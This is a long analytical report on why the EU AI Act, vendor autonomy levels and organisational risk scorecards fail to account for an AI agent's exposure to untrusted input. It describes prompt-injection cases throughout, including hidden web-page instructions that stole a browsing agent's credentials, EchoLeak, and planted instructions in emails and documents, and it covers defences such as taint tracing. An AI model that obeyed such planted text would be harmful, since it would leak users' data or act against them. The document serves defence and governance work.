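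Exposure can also influence how much protection a high-risk system needs, whether or not it should help determine the system's tier. Article 15 requires security measures appropriate to "the relevant circumstances and the risks". A recruitment system that accepts uploads from anyone should therefore need stronger defences than one that reads only forms from the company's own staff.

Providers will look to harmonised standards for the details, because a system that conforms to one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, April 2026) reviewed the drafts. The planned cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, flags open-ended code execution as a risk, but its working documents did not yet reflect the attack surveys by Kim and colleagues and by OWASP, which came out after its drafting cycle. Because much of the draft text is confidential,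 Nannini and colleagues often infer from the Act itself what the standards must contain. They argue, for example, that a standard for systems with tools must address privileges at the architectural level. This fits the technical evidence, since a limit that the surrounding software enforces still holds after an attacker has manipulated the model.

Only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month. Providers therefore have no official standard yet for how well a high-risk agent must resist prompt injection, although the duty does not apply to listed uses until December 2027.

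### Could the Commission add exposed agents to the list?

Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to Annex III without a new law. The risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must be at least as great as the risk from uses already on the list. Article 7(2) gives eleven criteria for judging this:

| Criterion | What the Commission considers |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The system's intended purpose |
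| Spread | How widely people use it or are likely to |
| Data | The nature and amount of data it processes |
| Autonomy | How independently it acts, and whether a human can override it |
| Track record | Harm it has already caused, or significant concerns about likely harm |
| Extent of harm | How intense the harm could be and how many people it could affect |
| Dependence | Whether people can opt out of the outcome |
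| Vulnerability | Imbalances of power between those affected and the system's user |
| Reversibility | How easily someone can correct the outcome |
| Benefit | The size and likelihood of the benefits |
| Existing law | Redress and protection that EU law already provides |

None of the criteria mentions exposure to attack. The data criterion comes close, but it concerns the kind of data, such as health records, not who wrote it. Exposure could still affect classification through the track record. If attackers repeatedly hijacked a certain kind of agent and people suffered harm, the Commission could take reports of that harm into account. It could also act on significant concerns before much harm had occurred, but nothing directs it to check who can supply text to a system.

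The Commission must, by contrast, consider autonomy when deciding whether to add a use to the list, although its draft guidelines give human involvement no effect on a system whose use is already listed. Legislators evidently saw autonomy as a source of risk and addressed it in the design of the list, and they could have done the same with exposure.

The Commission can also add a new use only if it falls within one of the eight existing areas. Maintaining an ordinary public code project does not obviously belong to any of them. Even a long series of attacks on issue-sorting agents would probably not let the Commission add that use, unless the software played a part in something like critical infrastructure.

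### Does the Act fit agents?

Gardhouse and Oueslati, of the policy organisation The Future Society, conclude that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice. They note that the Act predates highly capable agents. Its accuracy requirement presupposes that an answer is right or wrong, but an agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention. Article 14 requires a stop button or similar way to bring the system to a safe state, but an agent that has already sent a payment may have no safe state to return to.

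On security, they argue that the Act makes model providers responsible for addressing misuse, while agent providers have only general cybersecurity duties. They cite an incident in which hidden instructions on a web page led a browsing agent to steal its user's login credentials and send them to an outside server. Nannini and colleagues go further, arguing that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

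The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that the Act's existing definitions cover agents and that agents are not a separate category. An agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, so the rules for both apply. Nannini and colleagues agree that an agent meets every element of the definition of an AI system. The 2026 amendment barely addresses agents. Its list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems includes "Agentic AI" as an example of emerging technologies that no other code covers.

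The two sides hardly disagree about whether the Act covers agents. Gardhouse and Oueslati accept that it does, and the Commission calls its own thinking about agents "only preliminary". Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that on 16 November the Act's Advisory Forum discussed agents as a possible work stream. But coverage means less than the Commission's answer might suggest, because an agent can meet the definition of an AI system, fall into the minimal-risk category and owe no security duty under the Act, however many strangers can reach it.

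Another defence is that the Act was not meant to be a computer security law. Article 1 sets out its aim of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and Annex III lists uses in which a bad decision can cost someone a job, a benefit or their freedom. On this view, a stolen code credential is a matter for other laws. This explains the list well, but exposure to untrusted input can still matter to the Act's own aims. A hijacked mail assistant that leaks a patient's correspondence violates that patient's privacy, which is a fundamental right. The Act also defines risk partly by the probability of harm, which can depend on how many people can attack the system.

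A better reason for leaving exposure out of the risk categories is that the provider has to classify a system before selling it or putting it into service, when it may not know whether a customer will connect the system to a closed supplier mailbox or a public one. The customer would have to assign a category based on exposure, or the category would have to change from one deployment to the next.

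Nannini and colleagues hold that an agent's regulatory profile depends on its domain, the external actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. They do not list who can write the agent's input among these factors. But they tell providers to begin with a full inventory of the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. An accurate inventory of data flows would reveal most of an agent's exposure to untrusted input, even though no category in the Act depends on that exposure.

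### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, sets cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements, such as software and connected devices. It applies based on whether something is a digital product rather than on a list of uses. An agent sold as software can therefore be subject to security requirements under this law even if it carries minimal risk under the AI Act. Nannini and colleagues point out that a coding agent can also trigger the law when its code ends up in such a product.

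A high-risk AI system that meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them. The European Parliament and Council wrote this rule into the AI Act in 2026 to make it more visible. The rule affects how a provider demonstrates security but doesn't change the system's risk category.

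### Where the four example agents fall

Nannini and colleagues map common kinds of agents to the laws they trigger, which helps in placing the four examples.

| Agent | Exposure level | Likely category | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | 1 | Minimal risk | Carrying out salary payments is not a listed use |
| Issue sorting | 5 | Transparency | It replies directly to people who file issues |
| Website question-answering | 5 | Transparency | It talks directly to visitors |
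| CV screening | 4 or 5 | High-risk | Annex III lists recruitment and selection |

The payroll agent is probably in the lowest category, even though its task is important. In Nannini and colleagues' mapping, a finance agent becomes high-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness, but the payroll agent only pays amounts that the finance team has set. If it also decided bonuses by evaluating employees' performance, it would probably come under the high-risk employment uses. The Act therefore classifies by particular uses that legislators considered dangerous to health, safety or rights, not by the general importance of a task.

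The CV-screening agent almost certainly cannot be exempted from the high-risk category. Ranking applicants means judging them, which is more than a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The agent also evaluates people's suitability from their personal data, which is profiling and therefore rules out an exemption.

Changing only these agents' exposure would not change their risk categories. If the payroll agent accepted new bank details by email from anyone, its exposure would rise from level 1 to at least level 4, but it would still be minimal-risk under the Act. If the CV-screening agent handled only internal candidates, using forms that the personnel department had filled in, it would still be high-risk.

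The CV-screening agent is also the only one of the four that will have to withstand planted text under Article 15, from 2 December 2027. Despite the issue-sorting agent's exposure and access, the AI Act's main requirements for it are telling people they are dealing with an AI system and marking the text it generates as AI-generated.

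## What do vendors' autonomy levels measure?

The EU AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose. Companies that build or host agents usually start by assigning an autonomy level based on how independently the agent works, but they define that independence differently. Amazon Web Services combines what an agent may do with how closely people supervise it. NVIDIA ranks agents by how hard it is to predict where data will flow through them. Researchers at the University of Washington consider only the user's role in the work. None of these levels depends on who can write the content the agent reads, though NVIDIA tells designers to examine that separately.

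### Agency and autonomy

In *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (November 2025), AWS distinguishes agency from autonomy, which people often confuse. Agency is the range of actions an agent is permitted and able to take, such as which systems it can reach and what it can change there. Autonomy is how far it decides and acts without a person, including deciding when to run. A purchasing agent that can order from any supplier but needs a manager's signature on every order has high agency and low autonomy.

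Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, draw almost the same distinction and describe the reverse case, an agent with low agency and high autonomy. Its only tool is a calculator, but it runs continuously in the background and works through large volumes of sums with nobody watching.

A developer changes an agent's agency by adding or removing tools, and its autonomy by adding or removing approval steps. Removing an approval step does not change who can email the agent. Agency is harder than autonomy to separate from exposure, because a new tool such as a web browser lets the agent do more and exposes it to text written by strangers.

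### Booking a meeting in AWS's four scopes

AWS sorts agents into four scopes and illustrates all of them with an agent that helps someone arrange a meeting.

| Scope | Who starts the agent | What it may change | The meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no agency | A person | Nothing | It finds times when two colleagues are free, and the user sets up the meeting |
| 2, prescribed agency | A person | Only what a person approves | It suggests a time and sends the invitation once the user agrees |
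| 3, supervised agency | A person | Anything within its limits | It chooses the best time and books it without asking |
| 4, full agency | The agent itself | Anything within its limits | It reads in a meeting summary that six people agreed to a whiteboard session on Friday, and books it |

AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* states that Scope 4 "brings the most risk" and needs the most sophisticated controls. In *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, AWS recommends using the matrix to decide how strict an agent's controls should be.

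To place an agent in one of AWS's scopes, a company has to know whether a person starts it and whether a person approves its changes, but not whether that person is an employee or a stranger. A question-answering agent on a public website is in Scope 1 because a visitor starts it and it can't change anything. AWS recommends checking the user's identity in Scopes 1 to 3, but the owner of a public chatbot would have to drop that control to serve anonymous visitors, and the agent would still be in Scope 1.

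The calendar example has the same gap. If the company's calendar accepts invitations from outside, a stranger can write text that the agent reads in any of the four scopes. In Scope 4, an outsider may also be able to start the agent. AWS describes such agents as starting on "environmental triggers", a phrase that covers both a timer and a remark by an outside guest in a video call. If the guest gets the others to agree to meet on Friday, the meeting summary records it and the agent acts on it. That is harmless here and probably what everyone wants, but an outsider could use the same method to start an agent with access to more than calendars.

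AWS lists prompt injection among the main challenges even in Scope 1, and warns that attackers can plant false information in an agent's memory. But as in the AI Act, hostile input has no part in choosing a system's class, and comes up only among the protections the system needs once it has been classified.

Another weakness is that agency and autonomy rise together in the matrix, from none to limited to high to full, although AWS points out that an agent can have much of one and little of the other. Huang (2025) objects to combining them in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* and proposes a grid with three kinds of data operation (read, write, or both) and three degrees of independence. Each operation and each degree has a value from 1 to 3, and the risk score is the product of the two values. A fraud-detection agent that watches payments around the clock but can only raise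 alerts scores 1 × 3 = 3, the same as an agent that can read and write but needs approval for everything.

Huang's grid fits mixed cases better than AWS's single scale, but it also leaves out exposure to untrusted input. Fraudsters write part of what the fraud-detection agent reads, because they make some of the payments. The agent would still score 3 if it watched only transfers between a company's own accounts.

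### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement. They base their five levels on the user's role and illustrate each with the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and opens the sources while the agent suggests search terms and summarises on request. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The user and the agent each plan and carry out parts of the work, and the user can take over any of it. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent leads and asks the user which literature to explore further, and the user can ask for changes but can't edit the work directly. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or needs a password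 or consent for a consequential step. At level 5 the user is an observer with an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues keep the model, tools and computer the same at every autonomy level to show that autonomy is a design choice. Their example also shows that the level has little to do with exposure to untrusted input. The agent reads material from the open web at every level, so its sources of untrusted input hardly change, and anyone who can publish a page may be able to influence it.

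Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, whether a person or another AI agent. On a public website, that can be an attacker. Suppose a shop's refund agent works at level 4 and asks its user to confirm every refund. A dishonest customer will confirm their own refund. Approval protects the shop only if someone acting for the shop gives it, but the five roles do not distinguish approval by the shop from approval by the customer.

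Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent can operate with a given set of tools in a given environment. A developer who changed the tools or the environment would have to renew the certificate. Opening an internal agent to public email would plausibly count as a change of environment, so it could prompt a reassessment. But the proposed test measures how much user involvement the agent needs. Examiners first run the agent on its tasks without help, then add increasing help from a user until it reaches a pass mark, and they don't try to attack it at any stage.

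The levels are now also used beyond their original purpose. Some organisations' scorecards include autonomy as one of several inputs, and the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses these five levels to measure it.

### NVIDIA's levels and the paths data can take

The autonomy levels in NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* (February 2025) rank how difficult it is for a designer to list every route through a system and check whether any of them allows an attack. An attack on an agent needs a way to get the attacker's data in and something harmful for that data to trigger, so the designer checks whether any route connects the two.

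| Level | How the system runs | Possible routes | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One request leads to one model call | One | Ordinary security for the interface |
| 1 | Several calls run in a fixed order | One | Order the steps so that untrusted data stays away from sensitive tools |
| 2 | A model chooses between branches at fixed points, without loops | Several, but the designer can list them | Check each route, then isolate or clean the untrusted data |
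| 3 | A model freely chooses its next step and can revise its plan | Usually too many to list | Taint tracing and mandatory cleaning of untrusted data |

For levels 2 and 3, NVIDIA also suggests considering human approval just before a sensitive action.

A level 3 agent can have far more possible routes than a level 2 system. A level 2 system with two decision points and three branches at each has 3 × 3 = 9 routes, which a designer can check in an afternoon. If a level 3 agent can call any of five tools at every step, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible sequences of ten calls, and the number has no fixed upper limit if the agent can keep making calls.

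At a higher NVIDIA autonomy level, a system's behaviour is less predictable, so the effect of untrusted data is harder to assess. NVIDIA says that a higher level does not in itself mean a higher risk. Most of the risk comes from the tools. NVIDIA regards a tool as potentially sensitive if it needs the user's delegated authority or changes something physical, such as a tool that makes purchases, sends emails or sets a thermostat. If an agent has no such tool, the main danger from manipulating it is misinformation, however complicated its workflow.

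That is why NVIDIA analyses the flow of untrusted data and the security of each tool separately. A simple system with a powerful tool can be fairly low-risk if no untrusted input reaches the tool, and so can a fully autonomous system if it has no sensitive tools and someone checks its output before use. A single score for autonomy and tools would hide both cases. NVIDIA contrasts its approach with that of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which combines autonomy and tools in a quick overall rating.

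Others link autonomy and risk more directly. In its 2025 paper on agent security, Google warns that more autonomy in decision-making increases both the damage an agent's errors could do and its potential vulnerability to attackers. Willison quotes a stronger line from the paper, that autonomy and power "correlate directly with increased risk". *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes its own five levels of autonomy, each with new dangers. It rates simple question-answering bots, at the lowest level, as low-risk because their behaviour is so constrained.

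Much of the disagreement arises because other things change along with autonomy. Google's claim is about autonomy and power together, and the higher levels in Su and colleagues' scheme add memory, tools and planning as well as independence. An agent that gains all of these becomes more dangerous. NVIDIA argues that independence alone, without untrusted input or a sensitive tool, gives an attacker little to exploit. But where both are present, autonomy adds risk because a hijacked agent may act before anyone notices. NVIDIA accepts most of this, since it holds that keeping malicious data away from tools gets significantly harder with each level.

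*Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack*, an NVIDIA post from August 2026, describes four security profiles: isolated, connected, production and adversarial. An agent's profile depends on its authority, the possible impact and the likelihood of adversarial behaviour. The adversarial profile is for frontier models, models without guardrails and attack tests, where the agent itself may misbehave, so the last criterion is different from exposure to untrusted input. The payroll agent and the issue-sorting agent would both get the production profile, because both change live systems. The post describes documents and messages that redirect an agent as a common security gap, but not as a reason to move an agent to another profile.

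### How taint tracing works, and why loops defeat it

Taint tracing is the main defence that NVIDIA recommends specifically for level 3. The software marks everything that untrusted content has influenced, so that it can stop sensitive actions based on that content or send them to a person for review. The procedure has four steps:

1. The designer lists the sources that may carry untrusted input, such as incoming mail, and the tools that can do harm, such as payments.
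2. The software labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted when it arrives.
3. When the agent produces something new, the software labels it untrusted if any of the material behind it was untrusted.
4. Before a sensitive tool runs, the software checks the labels on the request and on the context that led to it. If either is untrusted, it blocks the call or asks a person.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the third step as a formula. If z comes from x and y, its label is ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y), where ⊔ selects the more restrictive of the two, so combining trusted and untrusted data gives untrusted data. If an email assistant summarises nine messages from colleagues and one from a stranger, the whole summary is untrusted, even if the stranger only asked about parking.

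At level 1, a designer can work out the labels on paper. If an agent reads visitors' feedback and then books a room for a staff meeting, the booking is tainted because the feedback was already in the agent's context. The booking would be clean if the designer made it the first step.

At level 3, the model receives the result of each step and uses it to help choose the next. An agent might read a trusted file, fetch a web page, go back to the file and then send a message. Once the web page is in its context, everything the agent produces is tainted, including its work on the trusted file. The designer can't prevent this by reordering the steps, because the agent chooses the order as it runs. NVIDIA therefore calls taint tracing in the general case "almost intractable" at level 3.

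NVIDIA recommends the method for exactly these systems, where the main difficulty is working out the labels before the agent runs. During a run, software can easily mark everything after the first web page as tainted. That marking is too broad to be much use, though, because every later sensitive step in the session then needs approval.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Kolluri et al., 2025) introduces FIDES, which limits the spread of taint by hiding untrusted results from the model that plans the work. The planner receives only a named placeholder, such as "email 1", which it can pass to a tool or to a second, isolated model that reads the content. The planner's context stays untainted unless the planner requests the text itself. FIDES completed a wide range of test tasks with what Kolluri and colleagues call a "modest loss in utility". For defences of this type, they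 put the drop in task completion at up to 30% on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks.

They argue that this comparison is unfair to the defences, because in practice an agent without defences has to ask a person before doing anything consequential. They prefer to count how many actions need approval. Their own agent, Prudentia, plans its actions around the security rules. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of content once, instead of asking about each action that follows. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, the user approves the email and the agent carries out all ten items, where the usual method would require ten approvals. On AgentDojo, Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions than FIDES.

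This saving depends on the user's judgement. A user who vouches for an email with a hidden eleventh instruction also releases that instruction. Kolluri and colleagues assume harmless conditions when they count approvals, so their figures don't measure how often users would make this mistake.

Their measure does show that how independently an agent can safely act depends partly on what it reads, which autonomy levels don't capture. An agent can take all ten actions without asking a person if its input is all trusted, but it has to stop and ask once its context includes a stranger's email.

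A checker can handle loops if the plan exists before the agent starts. *SPA* (2026) describes one that goes through such a plan step by step. If the plan repeats an action for each item in an untrusted list, the checker applies the list's restrictions to every step inside the loop. Even a fixed message, such as "Thank you for your report", counts as influenced by the list, because outsiders determine how many times the agent sends it. NVIDIA's harder case is an agent that rewrites its plan after reading each result.

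Tracing after the event has different problems, and *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) identifies three. Models paraphrase, so the attacker's meaning may remain without the original wording. Content can also change which tool the agent uses without any of its text appearing in the request, and a note in memory can affect the agent days later. The paper's system, NeuroTaint, tests for the second problem by replacing the suspect content with something neutral and checking whether the agent would still have made the same call.

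On 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928 and FIDES had 0.522. F1 combines the share of real flows a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Cai and colleagues built the test themselves around the three problems, and FIDES is designed to stop actions rather than reconstruct them, so the gap is weak evidence of which tool protects an agent better. NeuroTaint analyzes actions after they happen, so it can explain why an agent sent an email but can't prevent the agent from sending it.

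### GitHub ranks the content

GitHub's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter for agents that ranks the content of a code project by who wrote or endorsed it. There are five ranks. "Merged" is for changes that maintainers have accepted into the main code, and "approved" is for text from the project's owners, members and collaborators. "Unapproved" is for outside contributors, "none" is for people with no history in the project, and "blocked" is for banned accounts. The operator sets a minimum rank, and the filter removes anything ranked lower before the agent sees it.

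This ranks content, but the minimum also limits the agent's exposure. GitHub sets it to "approved" by default for public projects and applies no filter to private ones. Its recommendations give agents less autonomy when outsiders have more access to them. It recommends "merged" or "approved" for agents that change code, and "unapproved" for agents that sort issues. If an operator chooses "none", the agent reads everything, and GitHub advises against applying its output without review.

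The filter puts people with no earlier link to a project under "none", so the recommended setting for sorting issues would hide many first-time bug reports, which a public project presumably wants to read. A maintainer can also raise a comment to "approved" with a thumbs-up without noticing that it contains a hidden instruction. GitHub acknowledges that an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account gets that maintainer's rank.

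Filtering text also does not control who can start the agent. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated maintenance, notes that anyone can open an issue and so start runs that use up computing time.

### Can autonomy stand in for exposure?

Many organisations already record autonomy, so it would be a convenient substitute for exposure. The two rise together when a company lets outside events start an agent. While an employee must press a button before the issue-sorting agent reads a report, strangers can write its input but can't decide when it runs. Removing the button makes the agent more autonomous and turns each new report into an untrusted trigger, which moves the agent from level 4 to level 5 on the five-level exposure scale.

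But an agent can also start on a timer. The payroll agent runs monthly and reads only what the finance team writes, so it can be highly autonomous with almost no exposure to untrusted input. The same is true of Feng and colleagues' background calculator if all its sums come from inside the company.

Low autonomy with high exposure to untrusted input is more worrying than the reverse, because a low level may reassure people. An internal mail assistant that only answers employees' questions fits AWS's Scope 1, yet anyone who can email an employee can put text in its input. EchoLeak, a flaw that could make Microsoft's Copilot leak private data, arose in this setting.

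Human approval makes exposure to untrusted input matter less in some cases, which partly supports classifying agents by autonomy level. It helps when a hijacked agent tries to pay someone or delete a file. But it doesn't prevent a leak through an answer that nobody has to approve, and it becomes less effective as requests pile up. AWS warns that reviewers who have to approve every action may start to do so by reflex.

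The four example agents show how poorly the scales line up.

| Agent | Exposure level | AWS scope | NVIDIA level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | 1 | 4, if nobody approves the payments | 1 or 2 |
| Issue sorting | 5 | 4 | 3, if it chooses its own steps |
| Website question-answering | 5 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| CV screening | 4 or 5 | 1, if a recruiter starts it | 1 |

These placements involve some judgement. The payroll agent belongs in Scope 4 because it starts and acts by itself, although its permissions are much narrower than the broad access AWS associates with that scope. If each upload starts the CV-screening agent, no AWS scope fits, because the agent starts as a Scope 4 agent does but, like a Scope 1 agent, cannot change anything.

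Even so, AWS's top scope includes both the payroll agent and the issue-sorting agent, which are at opposite ends of the exposure scale, while the two agents that anyone online can reach are in the top and bottom scopes. NVIDIA's levels alone don't reliably separate agents by exposure either. They can put the payroll agent, which reads only the finance team's records, at level 1 with the CV-screening agent, which reads only what applicants send.

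NVIDIA's separate questions about untrusted data and sensitive tools sort the agents much better. The payroll agent has a sensitive tool but no untrusted input, the question-answering agent has untrusted input but no tool, and the issue-sorting agent has both. The CV-screening agent is harder to classify. It has no sensitive tool by NVIDIA's definition, so the main risk from a planted instruction would be misinformation, but that includes a false ranking, which can keep an honest applicant from getting an interview.

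## Do the risk scorecards used by organisations count exposure?

Autonomy levels leave out exposure. An organisation's scorecard could include it, because scorecards usually combine several questions, but few published ones cover who can write to the agent. Most rank an agent by what it may do, how sensitive its data is and how closely people watch it. They mention outsiders mainly as people the agent could harm. Singapore's guidance and the internal review at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, are partial exceptions.

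### Twelve dimensions, none for incoming text

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, from July 2026, is a questionnaire for organisations that build their own agents. An assessor scores an agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on each of twelve dimensions. The last column below shows illustrative scores for a typical knowledge assistant, an agent that looks up information and summarises it.

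| Dimension | What scores 3 | Knowledge assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | No real-time human oversight | 1 |
| Decision scope | Decisions for the whole enterprise | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Continuous feedback loops | 1 |
| Action authority | Full authority to execute transactions | 1 |
| System reach | Cross-domain or third-party systems | 1 |
| Blast radius | Enterprise-wide or public-facing | 1 |
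| Persistence | Long-term memory | 2 |
| Reversibility | Irreversible or cascading actions | 1 |
| Control authority | Directing fleets of other agents | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Regulated data or the firm's most valuable data | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | Combining data across sessions, or inferring new facts | 1 |
| Data egress paths | Several tools or external routes out | 1 |

The twelve scores add up to 14, an average of about 1.17. An agent is in Tier 1 (low risk) if every score is 1 and the average is below 1.5. It is in Tier 2 (medium) if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5. It is in Tier 3 (high) if any score is 3 or if it is at the highest of Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels. The knowledge assistant is in Tier 2 because it remembers the current session and may read internal documents.

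As written, the average never changes the result. An agent can't average 1.5 without at least one score above 1, and that score already puts it in Tier 2 or higher. So the tier is the highest score, apart from the autonomy rule. This is mostly intentional, since ARC's stated principle is that no number of low scores should offset a high one. In the worked examples, a decision-support agent averages only 1.42 but is in Tier 3 because it may handle regulated data. The weakness of such a rule is that a danger with no dimension of its own can't raise the tier.

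The scorecard has no dimension for exposure to untrusted input. "Data egress paths" covers the ways data can leave the agent, but an attacker who wants to steal data by prompt injection also needs a way to get text in. "System reach" comes nearest, because an agent that reads third-party systems scores 3. But an agent that reads only a company mailbox scores 1, because the mailbox is a single internal system, even if anyone can send email to it.

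The Responsible AI Institute's *Why Is Agent Risk Classification So Important?* sorts the twelve dimensions into four groups: autonomy and decision power, action authority and reach, persistence and control, and data authority and confidentiality. The institute, which developed the scheme, wants organisations to reclassify an agent when its action authority, tool access or data reach changes materially. Opening an internal mailbox to the public does not necessarily change any of these.

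### The public as possible victims

ARC does mention public-facing agents, but under blast radius, because a failure in one could hurt many people. The knowledge-assistant profile shows how uncertain this makes the result. It gives one set of scores, including a blast radius of 1, to both customer-facing agents that answer common questions and chatbots that search a firm's internal documents. On a literal reading, the customer-facing agent should score 3 for blast radius. Its total would then rise to 16 and its average to 1.33, moving it to Tier 3, where the recommended controls include third-party validation and sometimes board approval.

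That reading would put some exposed agents in the top tier, but it would not track exposure reliably. A newsletter agent that reads only staff drafts would score 3 for its large readership. An internal mail assistant that reads messages from anyone could score 1, because it serves one employee at a time.

Coding assistants get an extra list of 20 risk factors, including prompt injection, invisible characters and "rules file backdoors" (instructions hidden in the files that configure the assistant). These factors almost certainly don't affect the tier, because they replace a general checklist that influences which controls ARC recommends but not the tier, and the coding extension has no separate rule for counting them. In the worked example, a code-completion tool is in Tier 2 with a total of 14, the same as the knowledge assistant, and the explanation uses only the twelve dimensions.

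The omission is odd because ARC opens with a list of recent incidents, many of which it describes as indirect prompt injection. It lists "external exposure risk" as a subject for future versions but doesn't define it.

### Singapore counts external access twice

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026, now in version 1.5), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), counts exposure to untrusted input under access to external systems. The framework lists five factors that affect the likelihood of harm and five that affect its impact, and access to external systems is the only factor on both lists. It raises the likelihood because a more exposed agent is more vulnerable to prompt injection and cyberattacks. It raises the impact because an agent that sends data to outside services can leak the data or overload the services with requests.

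Sending data out and reading it in are different channels, so this isn't double counting. An agent that reads the open web but can't send anything out would be riskier only in terms of likelihood.

IMDA also tells assessors to consider who maintains the external systems, and contrasts an internal knowledge base run by trusted teams with the web. This is close to asking who can write what the agent reads, but "external" is an imperfect guide to that, since a company's own support mailbox can be one that anyone can write to. The factors also don't cover who can start the agent.

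The factors have no scores or tiers, so each organisation has to turn them into a decision itself. The framework's summary lists only the scope of an agent's actions, their reversibility and the agent's autonomy as examples of what determines risk. In a separate case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people reach through chat apps, IMDA advises setting the agent's autonomy according to how sensitive the data is and how critical the task is. Later, it lists restricting who can message the agent as one of the technical controls.

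### Password resets at Dayos

Companies that contributed case studies to the framework mostly assign tiers by consequence too. Dayos, which sells office automation software, built an agent to handle its own IT tickets and scored each type of ticket on how severe a mistake would be, whether someone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

Password resets, access requests and status enquiries fell into the most automated tier, which covers 60% of tickets. The agent proposes an action and the person who filed the ticket confirms it. No engineer takes part, though a reviewer audits a selection biweekly. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem but an engineer must approve the fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes and new releases of live software.

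Those three criteria classify a password reset as safe to automate; an administrator can reset the password again in a minute. But an impostor who obtains a reset can read the victim's mail in that minute, and nobody can undo that. The confirmation step doesn't help, because the impostor is the one who confirms.

Dayos's agent handles only internal requests, so an impostor would first need an employee's account or some other way into the ticket system. The rating may well be right there, but it could be wrong if another company copied the tiers for a public help desk. Each reset would look the same on severity, reversibility and ease of review, even though there would be far more possible impostors.

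IMDA also describes an agent at Bank of Singapore that drafts memos on where a client's wealth came from, using tax returns, property papers and other documents that the client supplies. As with the CV-screening agent, the person who provides the input has a stake in the result. The limits the bank lists all concern autonomy: the agent does narrow tasks, can't start itself and makes no decisions, and people check the documents and validate the memo. Those checks should catch many false claims, but reviewers may not notice if an instruction planted in a document makes the agent leave out a fact.

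Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, took exposure into account. Its 26 internal agents have access to as much company information as possible. When it built Howard, an agent that answers outsiders' questions, it judged the risk higher because untrusted third parties could compromise the agent. The internal agents prepare a special dataset for Howard, and employees read outsiders' messages before Howard receives them. The company expects to stop reviewing messages as Howard becomes more reliable, which would increase Howard's exposure without changing its task or data.

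### Stanford records the audience

Stanford University deals with applicants, patients, donors and research volunteers as well as its own staff. Its *Know Your Risks* rates every AI system as low, moderate or high risk, based mainly on the system's data, actions and autonomy, and then adds a deployment category.

| Category | Examples | Main risk | Some of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT | Sensitive data leaving the university | Training, a list of approved tools |
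| Internal workflow | IT ticket sorting, résumé screening | Privileged action at scale | Narrow credentials, sandboxing, human review |
| External-facing | Admissions chatbots, public website agents | Reputational, legal and regulatory harm | AI disclosure, output filters, a named person on call |

In Stanford's governance framework, the risk level is the severity of the consequences, and the category is the "point of action and audience exposure". A system is external-facing if people outside the university interact with it directly and receive its output. For a chatbot, this is also a fair guide to who supplies the input, because the people who read the answers also type the questions.

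For other agents, the category does not reflect their exposure to untrusted input. Résumé screening is an internal workflow because staff receive the rankings, although applicants write almost everything the agent reads. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which was affected by the EchoLeak flaw, is in the individual category because it works for one person, but anyone with that person's address can send email to the inbox.

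The safeguards also depend on the agent's audience. Those for external-facing agents, such as output filters and a notice that people are dealing with AI, protect people from misleading or offensive answers. Narrow credentials and sandboxing, which limit what an attacker can do with a hijacked agent, appear under internal workflows. This division suits a website chatbot with no tools, but an external-facing agent that can change records needs both sets of safeguards.

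Stanford lists prompt injection as a danger for both internal and external-facing agents, and its best practices advise everyone to treat retrieved documents and web pages as untrusted. A system must also have no "external-facing exposure" to be rated low risk, so opening it to the public can raise its risk level as well as change its category. But that condition is about who the system faces, so a résumé screener would meet it even though it reads text written by outsiders.

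### Consequences and safeguards

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, deliberately leaves likelihood out of its *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025). The assessment multiplies four scores, each from 1 to 3, for how much the business depends on the system, how autonomous it is, what permissions it has and how far a failure would reach. An agent that can change access policies in live systems scores 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 out of a possible 81, though the paper misprints the product as 48.

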